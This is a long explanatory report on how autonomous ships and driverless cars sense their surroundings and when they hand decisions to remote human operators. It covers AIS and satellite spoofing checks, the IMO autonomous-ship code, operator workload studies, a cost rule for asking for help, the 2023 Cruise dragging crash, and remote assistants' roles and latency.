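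Some AIS messages are deliberate fakes. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) describes an alternative called VDES, which adds authentication to make messages harder to fake. The rules introducing it should take effect on 1 January 2028. Authentication can confirm who sent a message, but not that the position in it is right. If a ship's own receiver calculated its position from fake signals, the ship would broadcast an authentic message with a false position.

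Cameras can detect boats without AIS and read a ship's lights and signal shapes, but only if the target covers enough pixels in the image. In a camera with a 60-degree view and 3,840 pixels across, a 5-metre boat is about five pixels wide at 2 nautical miles and about 20 at half a nautical mile. Low sun on the water produces a strip of bright flashes that can hide a boat completely. Infrared cameras detect heat and work at night, but a wet hull at nearly the same temperature as the sea can be almost invisible. Thick fog also weakens infrared light.

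The ship's motion also makes it hard to measure distance with a single camera. With a camera 20 metres above the water, software can estimate a boat's distance from its angle below the horizon. For a boat 2,000 metres away, that angle is 0.57 degrees. If the software misjudges the ship's pitch by 0.1 degrees, its estimate will be about 1,700 or 2,420 metres, depending on the direction of the error. Measuring from the visible horizon avoids this error, but haze often hides the horizon.

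Microphones replace the lookout's hearing. In fog, vessels sound their horns at least once every two minutes, and several microphones can find the direction of a blast from the small differences in its arrival time. Under COLREG, the horn of a 15-metre boat should carry about half a nautical mile, a distance that a ship at 15 knots covers in two minutes. The ship's microphones may therefore pick up only one blast before the ship reaches the boat, and none if its engines are too loud.

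Lidar on vessels is mainly useful at close range, for example when docking. *A comprehensive review of datasets and deep learning techniques for vision* (2024) concludes that cameras, lidar and radar together give uncrewed craft a better picture than any two of them. It describes a system by Haghbayan and colleagues that combines radar, lidar, and ordinary and infrared cameras by probabilistic data association. When several measurements could belong to the same boat, this method weights each by the probability that it does, instead of choosing one. The review also notes that there are few public recordings from several sensors at once, which limits the methods developers can build and test.

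### A trial with radar and lidar

The recordings in *Context-Aware Sensor Modeling for Asynchronous Multi-Sensor Tracking in Stone Soup* (2026) show how unevenly a vessel's sensors can cover its surroundings. The researchers fitted an uncrewed boat with a marine radar and a lidar, and all the moving vessels carried precise satellite loggers, so their true positions were known. The radar covered distances from 50 to 1,612 metres and updated 0.8 times a second, but it had a 65-degree blind sector behind the boat. The lidar updated ten times a second and was reliable up to 50 metres, with weaker coverage up to 80 metres.

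In the first of two sequences, three vessels moved among fixed sea marks and islets. One came within about 30 metres, so the tracking software had to switch from radar to lidar as it approached. The two sensors overlapped only between 50 and 80 metres, where the lidar was already unreliable. A boat approaching at 10 metres per second crosses that band in three seconds, during which the radar updates only two or three times.

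In the second sequence, the boat sailed about 30 metres from another uncrewed boat while other vessels manoeuvred further away. Some of them repeatedly disappeared into the radar's blind sector. Suppose the tracking software ignores the blind sector and is 99% sure that a vessel exists, and each sweep without an echo divides the odds by four. After five sweeps, or about six seconds, the probability falls to 9%, although the vessel has only moved behind the boat. The software should instead leave the probability unchanged while the vessel is in the blind sector, and treat its position as increasingly uncertain.

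These distances apply to one small boat. A large ship's radar is mounted higher and reaches much further, but the ship's funnel, masts and stacked containers create blind sectors.

### Checking radar, heading and position

An empty radar screen in mid-ocean can mean an empty sea or a failing radar. Many ships therefore have a performance monitor, a device near the antenna that picks up the radar's pulses and sends back a signal of known strength. If the signal looks weak on the screen, the transmitter or receiver is losing power. The monitor cannot show whether the radar would detect a small boat, because echoes from the waves can hide the boat's echo.

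Residual tests and protection levels work at sea as they do on the road, but ships can also compare AIS with radar. AIS gives another vessel's position on the Earth, while radar gives its distance and direction from the ship. To compare them, software adds the radar measurement to the ship's own position. The pattern of differences across several vessels can help identify a fault.

| What the software finds | Likely explanation |
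|---|---|
| One vessel's AIS position differs from its radar echo | That vessel's AIS is wrong, or the software has matched the wrong pair |
| All the positions differ by the same distance in the same direction | The ship's own position is wrong |
| The differences grow with distance, as if the radar image had rotated | The ship's heading or the radar's alignment is wrong |
| A radar echo has no AIS message | A vessel without AIS, or clutter |
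| An AIS message has no radar echo | A false message, or a vessel that the radar cannot detect |

A heading error of two degrees shifts the calculated position of a vessel 6 nautical miles away by about 390 metres, but that of a vessel one nautical mile away by only 65 metres. Comparing AIS with radar fails to reveal interference that gives every ship in the area the same false shift in position, because the two then agree. A ship near land can still detect the error because the coastline on its radar doesn't line up with the chart, but a ship in mid-ocean has no coastline to compare.

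A vessel can check its heading by comparing two instruments. A gyrocompass finds north from the Earth's rotation, and a satellite compass calculates heading from the positions of two or more antennas. A lasting difference between them means at least one is wrong. The two are not fully independent, though, because many ships use speed and latitude from the satellite receiver to correct the gyrocompass. Without a correction for speed and latitude, a gyrocompass on a ship sailing due north at 15 knots at a latitude of 60 degrees is off by 1.9 degrees.

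Software cannot simply check a ship's heading against its direction of travel, as it might for a car on a straight road. A ship that steers due north at 10 knots across a 2-knot current travels about 11 degrees off its heading.

A jammer drowns out the satellite signals with noise. The receiver then usually loses its position, which is easy to notice. A spoofer is more dangerous because it sends false signals that produce a plausible but wrong position. Signs of spoofing include a sudden jump in position or time, unusually strong signals, and signals from supposedly different satellites that all arrive from one direction.

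The ship can also compare the satellite position with dead reckoning, which calculates a position from the last known one using speed and heading. If the speed is wrong by 2% and the heading by one degree, the calculated position of a ship at 15 knots is off by 0.4 nautical miles after an hour. An unknown current of one knot can add as much as another mile. Dead reckoning is therefore accurate enough to reveal a sudden jump of 10 miles in the satellite position. A spoofer who moves the position by 100 metres every ten minutes is harder to detect, because the effect looks like a current of a third of a knot. Near land, radar distances to charted objects and depths from the echo sounder are better checks.

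The crewed container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground near Jeddah in the Red Sea in May 2025, when interference with satellite positioning was common there. Windward, a maritime data company, studied the ship's AIS track and attributed the grounding to jamming, which is possible but unproven. A distorted track suggests that something disturbed the ship's positioning receiver, but it doesn't reveal whether the crew were steering by that receiver or what their radar showed.

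### Minutes instead of seconds

Two ships that meet head-on at 15 knots each close at 30 knots. If they first detect each other at 2 nautical miles, they have 4 minutes before they collide. Two large ships that detect each other at 11 nautical miles have 22 minutes at the same speed. By comparison, a car travelling at 30 metres per second that detects a stationary obstacle 200 metres ahead reaches it in 6.7 seconds.

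COLREG requires two ships meeting head-on to both turn to starboard (right). Suppose one ship turns 30 degrees when they are a mile apart and the other keeps its course. They pass about 500 metres apart, ignoring the time the turn takes. The first ship can therefore spend up to 120 seconds deciding. Even if its radar takes 30 seconds to confirm the other ship, that leaves up to 90 seconds to consult a person. Sending a message and getting a reply through a high-orbit satellite adds only about half a second.

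Those minutes are available only if the ship detects the other vessel early. A ship at 15 knots that first detects a stationary fishing boat at half a mile will reach it in two minutes. If the ship takes 30 seconds to respond to its rudder and another 52 to move 200 metres to one side, only 38 seconds remain to decide. The boats that radar and AIS are most likely to miss therefore leave a remote person the least time.

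The person must also understand the situation before acting. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues used expert knowledge to study how long an operator needs to take over an ocean-going merchant ship safely, and what circumstances would make a takeover necessary. The IMO code requires "ample time and sufficient information" for a takeover but doesn't specify how many seconds. A ship's designers have to estimate the time needed and then choose sensors that can detect hazards early enough to provide it.

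### Nowhere to pull over

A car whose perception is uncertain can usually stop within a few seconds. The IMO's manoeuvring standards generally allow a ship 15 times its length to stop with its engine in full reverse, which is 3 kilometres for a 200-metre ship. Stopping over that distance from 15 knots takes about 13 minutes if the ship slows steadily, so neither ship in the head-on example could stop in time.

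A stopped ship still drifts with the wind and current, and it loses most of its ability to steer because a rudder needs water flowing past it. Other vessels have to avoid it, and in a busy channel it may be more dangerous than if it had kept moving slowly. COLREG lets a vessel slow down or stop to gain time to assess a situation, but the crew or the software has to judge whether that is safe in the surrounding traffic.

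The right fallback depends on the place and the fault. In shallow water, the ship can anchor. In the open sea, it can drift or keep moving slowly into the waves. If it has suitable thrusters, it can hold its position, but this needs power and a reliable position fix, so it is a poor choice when jamming caused the problem. A ship drifting at one knot towards rocks 3 nautical miles away has three hours in which a tug might reach it. Meanwhile, it still has to keep a lookout, so its sensors have to keep working.

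Under the IMO code, a ship is in a "degraded state" when one system leaves its operational design domain, but this need not end the voyage. If fog blocks the cameras' view, for example, the ship may be able to slow down and rely on radar. The ship enters a fallback state only when it leaves its operational envelope, and contingency plans apply if the fallback fails.

Each fallback should be testable and avoid harm to people, other ships and the environment. Depending on the risk assessment, more than one independent fallback should be available at any time. The code also calls for anchors that people ashore or the ship's own systems can release, and for machinery that can support the fallback even when the link to shore is down.

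A small river ferry can stop quickly, but its passengers may need help while no crew are aboard. *Emergency Response for Uncrewed MASS Passenger Ferries* (Costa, Bram and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which someone fell overboard, a fire broke out, the passengers had to evacuate and the ferry lost contact with shore. The exercise involved a remote operator, professional rescuers and people playing passengers. The loss of contact is a particularly useful part of the test because the passengers must then rely on instructions they have already received or can find on board.

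### Remote operations centres

A remote operations centre receives data from a ship's sensors and machinery, displays it at workstations, and sends back commands. The ship's own system may do most of the navigation, but the staff ashore can have far more authority than a driverless taxi's remote assistants, because they can sometimes steer the ship.

The link is often the weakest part of this arrangement. Suppose a ship has eight cameras that each need 5 megabits per second, or 40 in total. A list of 100 tracked objects, updated every second at 50 bytes each, needs a thousandth of that. If the connection slows to 2 megabits per second, the ship can still send the list, its alarms and an occasional picture, but not live video from every side. The IMO code therefore requires operators to rank data in advance, so that the most important data still gets through. The link should also keep its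 full capacity after any single failure.

When control passes between the ship and the shore, or between two workstations, only one place may have control at a time, and both ends must show which one has it. A human master is responsible for the ship throughout. The master may work ashore if nobody is aboard, but should be on the ship if anyone is. The override for the automated navigation must be simple to use, immediate, and independent of the system it overrides.

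Several projects have tried such centres while keeping people aboard as a safeguard. The *Yara Birkeland*, an 80-metre electric container ship, entered service in 2022 on a short stretch of the Norwegian coast, with a centre in Horten to monitor it. In early 2022, as part of Japan's MEGURI2040 programme, the container ship *Suzaku* made a round trip of about 790 kilometres between Tokyo Bay and Ise Bay while staff at a centre in Chiba monitored it. Also in 2022, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) carried members of the public across a canal in Trondheim on *milliAmpere 2*, a small automated ferry.

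*Will captains hesitate to intervene in autonomous ferry operations* (Aarset, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Norway's public roads administration was planning to use automated ferries extensively between Lavik and Oppedal from that autumn, with monitoring from shore. In the article, two NTNU researchers, Asbjørn Lein Aalberg and Ole Andreas Alsos, are concerned that an operator who faces a penalty for taking control from the automation may hesitate when the ferry needs help. A contract that counts every intervention as a failure could therefore make the ferry less safe while making the automation look better.

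An operator ashore also loses what sailors call "ship sense", the information that comes from feeling the ship move and hearing its engines. Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Situation awareness by design* reports that Alsos and his colleagues went through seven rounds of design to develop Prometheus, a workstation meant to make remote operators feel connected to the vessel. Arholm's *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface* (2019) cites an earlier test in which copying a ship's bridge onto screens did not work well. It also cites a study in which six bridge officers listed 165 pieces of information that an operator ashore would need, far more than anyone could follow at once.

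### Supervising several ships

A remote operations centre makes more business sense if one person can supervise several ships. Porathe (2023), in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, describes this as the likely arrangement on long ocean crossings. MUNIN, an early European research project on uncrewed ships, proposed six ships per operator. The operator would look closely at each ship for five minutes and then watch all six passively for 30 minutes.

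If that cycle repeated every hour, a ship at 15 knots would cover almost 14 nautical miles between close looks. Alarms would have to catch nearly every problem in between. Arholm notes that MUNIN's report did not explain how the project arrived at six ships or how it tested the idea, and that the report marked the results as inconclusive.

Arholm tested how the number of ships affects the people supervising them. He divided 13 men with some navigation experience into three groups, which supervised one, three or six simulated ships. Each man completed four scenarios. The first was uneventful, to build trust in the automation, and the other three contained deliberate incidents. The groups with three and six ships felt less aware of what was happening and reported a higher workload than the group with one. Each group had only four or five people, so the study cannot establish a safe number of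 ships. It also used the first version of one interface, and a better one might allow more ships.

Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, ran a larger experiment with 32 participants. Each participant first responded to a handover, in which the automation detected a critical event and passed control to them, and then to a takeover, in which they had to notice the event themselves. The researchers varied five conditions.

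| Condition | Comparison | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Gamers or ship navigators | Neither group did better overall |
| Passive monitoring beforehand | 5 or 30 minutes | Minor, although it affected boredom |
| Number of ships | One or three | Worse with three |
| Time to act | 20 or 60 seconds | Worse with 20 seconds |
| Decision support system | Available or not | Worse without it |

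The result for time matters most for sensor design. The operator in the earlier example of the fishing boat at half a mile had 38 seconds, which is between the two times tested in the experiment. An operator who is also watching two other ships would probably do worse. The experiment cannot show how much worse, because it had 32 participants and its five conditions, with two options each, make 32 combinations.

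The small effect of monitoring time may not hold in real operations, because half an hour is short compared with a normal watch of several hours, and operators on an ocean crossing might go for weeks without a critical event. Gamers' success in a short simulation also does not show that they could replace navigators, who have to understand COLREG and the habits of other crews in situations the experiment did not include.

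Takeovers are a particular concern because they depend on the operator noticing what the automation has missed. Arholm describes a study of 12 participants in which nearly everyone without specific training failed to notice an automation fault that triggered no alarm. *Command and Control of Unmanned Vessels* warns that when a complex system fails suddenly, operators who cannot see how it works may be too overloaded to find the cause in time. More automation can let one person supervise more ships, but it also gives that person less practice and less reason to watch closely.

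The IMO code sets no maximum number of ships per operator. A centre needs a certificate for each ship it operates, and adding a second ship may require the authorities to review the assumptions behind the first approval. Workstations that show alerts from several ships should sort them by ship and let the operator pass the alerts from some ships to a colleague. In an emergency, dedicated operators, including the master, should be able to take control of the affected ship until the emergency is over. A centre that normally has one person for six ships therefore needs others who can step in quickly.

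### The new international code

The IMO adopted the code at a meeting in London held from 13 to 22 May 2026, after twice postponing its original target of 2024. The code took effect on 1 July as a voluntary code, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026), so governments can test it before it becomes binding. The IMO expects work on a mandatory version to follow in 2028, with adoption by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032.

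The code covers cargo ships under SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea. It excludes warships, high-speed cargo craft and passenger ships, including the ferries at Lavik and Trondheim. SOLAS mostly concerns international voyages, so a ship like the *Yara Birkeland*, which sails only within Norway, comes under the code only if the national authorities choose to apply it. Many of the first automated vessels are ferries and coastal ships, so much of the early experience will come from vessels the code does not formally cover.

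The IMO code sets goals for sensing instead of technical limits. An automated system should be able to detect whether it is within its operational design domain, and the navigation system should continuously analyse the situation and predict how it will develop. The navigation chapter does not specify which sensors to use, how far away they must detect a small boat or how often they may miss one. This leaves room for new technology, but two countries could approve ships with very different abilities to detect a wooden fishing boat at night.

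The code also requires ships to keep electronic records for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct what the automation and any remote operators did. If authorities collect these records during the trial period, they could measure how often automated ships miss small boats or ask for help too late, and base the limits in the mandatory version on the results.

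## When should a vehicle ask a person for help?

In 2014, engineers at Google, whose self-driving car project later became Waymo, applied for patents on several ways for a car to decide when to ask. *Assisted perception for autonomous vehicles* (Fairfield, Herbach and Furman, 2015) describes the simplest, in which the car compares each of the detector's confidence scores with a threshold. If a score is too low, the car sends a remote person the camera image, with a box around the object and a question such as "Is this a stop sign?" The person confirms the software's guess or corrects it.

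Meanwhile, the car can act on its provisional reading, for example by stopping for the possible sign. The design accepts more false detections to miss fewer objects, because a person can dismiss the false ones. The threshold can also vary by object. For example, it can be lower for the brake lights of the vehicle ahead, so that the car responds to weaker evidence instead of waiting for an answer.

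A related patent, *Remote assistance for an autonomous vehicle in low confidence situations* (Fairfield and Herbach, 2016), covers doubt about the car's operation as a whole. Its triggers for requesting help include uncertainty about the car's own position, a warning from a sensor, and being unable to move for a certain time.

In a third patent, the car asks for help in every situation on a fixed list, even if its software finds nothing wrong (Fairfield, Herbach and Furman, 2019, *Remote assistance for autonomous vehicles in predetermined situations*). Examples include left turns across oncoming traffic, blocked lanes and temporary stop signs. A situation can go on the list if the car can recognise it, ask a useful question about it and interpret the answer automatically. The list may have to be short to limit delays and the demand for remote assistants.

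Patents show what engineers thought of, but they don't establish that a company uses it. The legal claims of the 2019 patent cover only checks on passengers, such as counting them after a drop-off, and the driving examples appear only in its description. The question a Waymo car sent about a school bus in Austin closely resembles the stop-sign example, but it doesn't show what triggered the request.

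### A rule for asking

Suppose a car can either act on its own reading or ask a person. Let *p* be the chance of an error if it acts alone, and *q* the chance of an error after a person answers. *C* is the cost of an error and *D* is the cost of the delay. Acting alone has an expected cost of *pC*, and asking has an expected cost of *qC* + *D*. Asking is therefore better when

*p* > *q* + *D*/*C*

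Suppose *C* = 1,000, *D* = 1 and *q* = 0.002. The threshold is 0.002 + 0.001 = 0.003, so the car should ask if its chance of being wrong is more than 0.3%. If a queue for assistants raises *D* to 20, the threshold rises to 0.022, or 2.2%. A car with a 1% chance of error should then ask when assistants are free but act alone when they are busy.

The rule is a version of the "reject option" that C. K. Chow analysed in 1970 for programs that recognise printed characters. Chow's program could reject a character instead of classifying it, for a fixed penalty. If correct answers carry no penalty, the program should reject a character when its chance of error exceeds the penalty for rejecting divided by the penalty for an error. For a car, the penalty for asking a person is *qC* + *D*, where *qC* accounts for the chance that the person is also wrong. Dividing this sum by *C* gives the same threshold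 as before.

Besides driving on normally or asking for help, a car can often act cautiously. Suppose an error counts as a loss of 1,000. If the car drives on normally, it has a 1% chance of error, so its expected loss is 10. If it asks, its expected loss is 0.002 × 1,000 + 1 = 3. If it steers slowly around the object, with an error rate of 0.001 and a loss of 0.5 from the delay, its expected loss is 0.001 × 1,000 + 0.5 = 1.5. The car should then steer around the object without asking.

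### Where the rule breaks down

The rule requires much more accurate probabilities than detectors usually provide. Beemelmanns and colleagues' camera detector still has a calibration error of 5.3% after correction, almost 18 times the threshold of 0.003 (0.3%). Engineers would need about 1,000 error-free test cases to show with 95% confidence that the error rate in a given type of situation is below 0.003.

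When a car misses an object, it estimates *p* as low even though *p* is high, so under the rule it will not ask for help. A fixed list of situations in which the car always asks partly solves this problem. For example, a car that always asks before passing a stopped bus doesn't first have to judge its own perception unreliable, although it still has to recognise the bus.

*p* should also be the chance that the vehicle acts wrongly, not the chance that it mislabels an object. A car that mistakes a suitcase in its lane for a cardboard box should steer around it either way, so asking a person would only cause a delay.

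Errors also differ in severity. *C* might be 10 for stopping at a stop sign that does not exist and 1,000 for running a real one. With *D* = 1 and *q* = 0.002, the thresholds are 0.102 for the needless stop and 0.003 for running the sign. When both errors are possible, the car has to multiply each error's probability by its *C*, add up the results for acting alone and for asking, and compare the two totals. For very severe errors, *D*/*C* is close to zero, so the car should ask whenever the person is more likely to be right.

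That isn't always the case, because the person may miss the same things as the machine. For example, someone who sees only the car's video can't see a pedestrian who is invisible in it. So *q* has to be measured on the kinds of images that cars send, which are harder than average. Suppose assistants make errors on 0.2% of ordinary images but on 6% of images taken in thick fog, where the car is wrong 5% of the time. Asking in fog then makes an error more likely, even though it would look clearly worthwhile judging by the 0.2% figure.

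### Forms of request

Some requests need only a yes or no, while others let the person change the information from which the car plans its path.

| Form of request | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm a reading | "Is this a stop sign?" | The question may suggest the answer |
| Classify an object | The person names an object that the software cannot identify | The software needs to know what to do with each answer |
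| Choose a plan | Pass a stopped car on the left or the right | The best plan may not be on the list |
| Draw a path | A line around a vehicle that is blocking a junction | The scene may change after the person draws the line |
| Correct the scene | Mark an area as safe to drive through | The car may ignore a real object that the person overlooked |

In Fairfield and Herbach's patent, the person chooses from a list of plans shown next to live video and a picture of what the software has detected. The screen can also show how old the data are. The person's answer can set a level of caution or a speed range, or specify which part of the scene the car should watch before it proceeds.

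Path drawing is one of the tools used most often by remote staff at Motional, a developer of driverless taxis. A staff member draws a line past an obstruction and the car follows it. Motional rejects remote driving because it would need a constant high-quality connection with no latency.

Feiler and Diermeyer, researchers at the Technical University of Munich, object to having a person draw a path for the vehicle. They argue that planning software usually searches all the free space for a route, so if a route exists and the software can't find it, the mistake is probably in perception, and a person should correct that instead. Their argument is convincing for a phantom obstacle, but less so when the obstacle is real and traffic rules limit the planner. If a broken-down lorry blocks the lane, for example, the software may correctly detect the free space beside it but need permission to cross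 a solid line.

### Correcting the perceived scene

In *The Perception Modification Concept to Free the Path of An Automated Vehicle Remotely*, Feiler and Diermeyer propose a program that sits between the perception system and the planner. It handles two descriptions of the surroundings, a list of objects and an occupancy grid, which is a map of small squares that the software marks as free or occupied. A phantom obstacle can appear in both, so removing it from only one may not free the car.

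The remote operator sees the car's video around a three-dimensional model of the scene, with the detections, lidar points and planned path. The operator marks an area of the road as safe to drive through, and the planner then ignores any detections inside it. The car stays still while the screen shows the new path, and moves only after the operator checks the path and switches to driving mode.

The car still handles everything outside the marked area. The person has to watch the area itself and cancel the marking if it becomes unsafe, so Feiler and Diermeyer recommend limiting the car's speed. Suppose it takes 1.6 seconds for the person to react and the command to arrive, and the car then brakes at 4 metres per second squared. At 10 km/h, the car would travel about 5 metres in total before stopping, and at 30 km/h it would travel 22 metres.

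If a remote assistant has to cancel the marking as soon as a child walks into the area, that is a safety-critical intervention, which counts as remote driving under the British definition. A safer version might ignore only the detection that the assistant dismissed and still brake for new ones. But a phantom that disappears and returns could then count as a new detection and stop the car again.

Feiler and Diermeyer tested their program in a simulator with five cases. In four of them, a phantom obstacle was in the object list, in the grid, in both, or in the grid one metre in front of a real object. The program let the operator clear these phantoms so that the car could continue. In the fifth case the obstacle was real, and the operator recognised that the car was right to stop.

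The tests show that the method can work, but not how often people would misuse it. The simulated car could only drive straight ahead. Feiler and Diermeyer expect the method to be less tiring than remote driving but did not measure workload. They also left out network latency, which they estimate would add 45 to 59 milliseconds or more.

### Before or after stopping

A car can ask for help as soon as it detects a possible problem ahead, or it can stop first. Suppose its lane is blocked 150 metres ahead and an answer takes 30 seconds. If the car stops at the obstruction before asking, it waits there, stopped in the lane, for 30 seconds. If it asks immediately and slows to 20 km/h, it reaches the obstruction in 27 seconds and waits only about 3.

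Asking early also has drawbacks. A distant object covers few pixels, so the person may not be able to tell what it is either. The software can also recognize many doubtful objects as harmless once the car gets closer. If this happens with four out of five, a car that asks at first sight makes five times as many requests as one that waits.

An answer can also become outdated. Suppose a person watches video that is half a second old and takes another second to confirm that the road is clear for a left turn. An oncoming car at 50 km/h has moved about 21 metres since the camera recorded the image. A person can confirm well in advance that a road is closed, but the car has to check for moving traffic itself just before it turns.

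A car can prepare for a help request before making it. *Systems and Methods for Dynamic Data Buffering for Autonomous Vehicle Remote Assistance*, a patent application from Uber (Eperjesi, Huang and Zhukov, 2022), describes a car that can start saving or transmitting sensor data when it detects a possible problem, such as a fallen tree, or when it is in a place where earlier cars often needed help. If the car later asks for help, the person can replay its approach as well as watch live video. The replay might show a pedestrian who has since walked behind a parked van.

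The Google engineers suggest warning assistants before situations the car can predict from its route, such as a left turn across traffic, so that an assistant can be ready when the car arrives. For most doubtful objects, it seems best for the car to slow down and save data early, but to ask for help only if the doubt remains at close range.

### Learning when to ask

Developers can also train software to decide when to ask, an approach called learning to defer. The network gets an extra output, "ask". Training penalizes it for each wrong answer it gives and, when it asks, for the delay and any error in the person's recorded answer. The network can therefore learn to ask where people do better than it does, rather than whenever its confidence is low. It could learn, for example, that asking does not help in thick fog.

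The right training data is hard to get because a fleet's records contain people's answers only for situations in which a car asked for help. The records therefore leave out cases in which the software was confident and wrong. Developers could correct for this by having people review a random sample of confident decisions after the drive.

Conformal prediction offers another way to set the threshold. The software lists every plan that it can't rule out at a chosen error rate, such as 5%, and asks a person for help only if the list contains more than one plan. If the only plan on the list is to pass on the left, the car does so without asking. With a 5% error rate, the correct plan is on the list at least 95% of the time, provided that new situations resemble the calibration examples.

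Motional describes using past requests to reduce the need for help. When a path drawn by a person gets a car past an obstruction, the company can use the path and the car's sensor data to train a model, without further labelling. The next time a car is stuck in a similar place, the model proposes a path for a person to approve. But a path that worked once isn't necessarily a safe example, because it may have worked by luck.

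Motional also proposes software that decides which request a person should answer first. Crashes and encounters with emergency vehicles would have high priority. The software would also consider whether the car has a passenger, how long it has been stuck, and whether it is merely in a traffic jam.

### When there is no time to ask

The rule for asking assumes that the car can wait safely. If the car has a small chance *w* of crashing while it waits, the threshold becomes approximately *q* + *w* + *D*/*C*. If the car is about to hit something, *w* is close to 1 and asking is useless, so the car has to brake or steer by itself, even if it can't identify the object.

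A car that has low confidence in its perception still needs it to pull over as a fallback. It has to determine which lane it is in, where the kerb is, and whether the space beside and beneath it is clear. Stopping in its lane requires much less information. That is usually the better choice after a possible collision on a slow city street, but a car stopped in a freeway lane could be hit within seconds.

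### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her along the road. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate the technical causes and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators and the media, according to Cruise's announcement of the findings. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two reports into a timeline. Koopman cautions readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

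| Time from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | A human-driven Nissan in the next lane hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 s | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 metres ahead of it |
| −0.41 s | The car's software predicts a collision |
| −0.25 s | The software sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 s | The car hits her at 30 km/h |
| 1.78 s | The car stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 s | The car starts to pull over |
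| Within 5 s | Remote assistants connect while it is still moving |
| 5.8 s | Wheel slip triggers a restricted mode that slows the car |
| 8.8 s | The car stops for good, after dragging her about 6 metres |

No request for help could have prevented the first impact, because the pedestrian had been in the car's lane for less than a second. Koopman cites Exponent's finding that the car could have prevented it by braking as soon as she entered the lane. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported Exponent's conclusion that the car had accurately tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan. But Koopman's timeline shows that the software stopped tracking her steadily two seconds before the impact. It braked because something was in the road ahead, without reliably identifying a person.

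The dragging was different, because the car had already stopped. According to Reuters' *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* (2024), its software decided to pull over because of three errors: it failed to locate the woman, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own position. It classified the frontal impact as a side impact, and it was designed to pull over after a side impact. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reported that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb but failed to detect this. The manoeuvre meant to reduce the risk therefore depended on the same perception that had just failed.

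The car started moving again 0.05 seconds after it stopped, too soon for anyone to intervene. Remote assistants connected no more than about three seconds later. One recalled seeing the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps, according to the Quinn Emanuel report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. If the car had waited even half a minute, an assistant could probably have told it to stay where it was.

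With the illustrative figures used earlier, the car should have waited unless it was more than 99.7% sure that nobody was underneath. But a rule based on the car's own confidence might still have failed, because the software had misclassified the impact. A fixed rule to stay still and ask for help after any collision would have required only that the car detect the collision, which it did. Koopman similarly recommends waiting briefly for remote assistance, and argues that a car should not move until it has located every nearby pedestrian, including anyone beneath it.

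He suggests that Cruise may have designed its cars to move quickly because of earlier criticism that they blocked traffic. But this car had no passengers and was on a city street with a 25 mph speed limit, so waiting would probably have done little harm.

The car might have dragged her as far as 30 metres if its wheels had not slipped. A camera on its left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified them. The wheel-slip check limited the harm because it did not depend on recognising a person.

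California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly because, it said, Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. The Quinn Emanuel report found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company's first meetings with regulators, where Cruise's staff relied on a video to show it instead of mentioning it. In November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles because their software could make them pull over after a collision when they should stay still (NHTSA recall 23E-086). The chief executive resigned, and the company cut its workforce by 24%. In December 2024, General Motors announced that it would stop funding Cruise's driverless taxi business and merge Cruise's technical work with its own.

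## What do remote assistants do, and how reliable are their answers?

Remote assistants answer a vehicle's questions, suggest paths and deal with the aftermath of crashes. Much of the public detail about their work comes from an inquiry by US senator Edward Markey, who wrote to seven companies on 3 February 2026. Aurora, a driverless truck company, replied in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) that its assistants can advise a truck but cannot drive it. The other six companies sent their own letters by 26 March.

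Some of them later gave latency figures to Senator Edward J. Markey's staff, and his office published them in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The averages and medians in the table cover one direction only, either from the vehicle to the assistant or back.

| Company | Who starts a session | What the assistant may do | Remote driving | Where assistants work | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | The truck | Give information or advice | No | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given |
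| May Mobility | Unclear | Suggest or approve driving choices | No | Michigan | 100–140 ms; worst case 500 ms |
| Motional | The car | Approve the car's plan, suggest another path, direct it to stop | No | Nevada | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
| Nuro | Apparently the car | Give limited, structured input | No | United States | 200 ms |
| Tesla | The car or a rider | Advise, change the path, nudge the car, restart its systems | Yes, as a last resort | Texas, California | Not given |
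| Waymo | The car | Answer questions, suggest paths | No | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | Median 150 ms (US), 250 ms (abroad) |
| Zoox | The car | Assess the scene, suggest a path | No | United States | Worst case 333 ms |

Who starts a session affects what the assistant is responsible for. Waymo's assistants do not watch for trouble, so the company does not expect them to notice a mistake if the car doesn't ask for help. Zoox's letter describes staff who monitor the fleet but stay out of driving decisions until a car asks for help. May Mobility refers to the rate at which its staff start sessions, so they may be able to start one without a request, but the company does not explain when they would.

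Waymo's remote assistants do tasks ranging from checking whether a cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle, and they need a separate certification for each type of request. The car keeps working on the question while it waits. According to Waymo's letter, in the vast majority of cases the car finds the answer before the assistant replies. The questions that assistants settle are therefore probably harder than average.

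The mix of requests can also change as the software improves. In 2022, about 90% of Motional's remote sessions concerned unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% in 2026. These shares do not show whether the total number of sessions fell.

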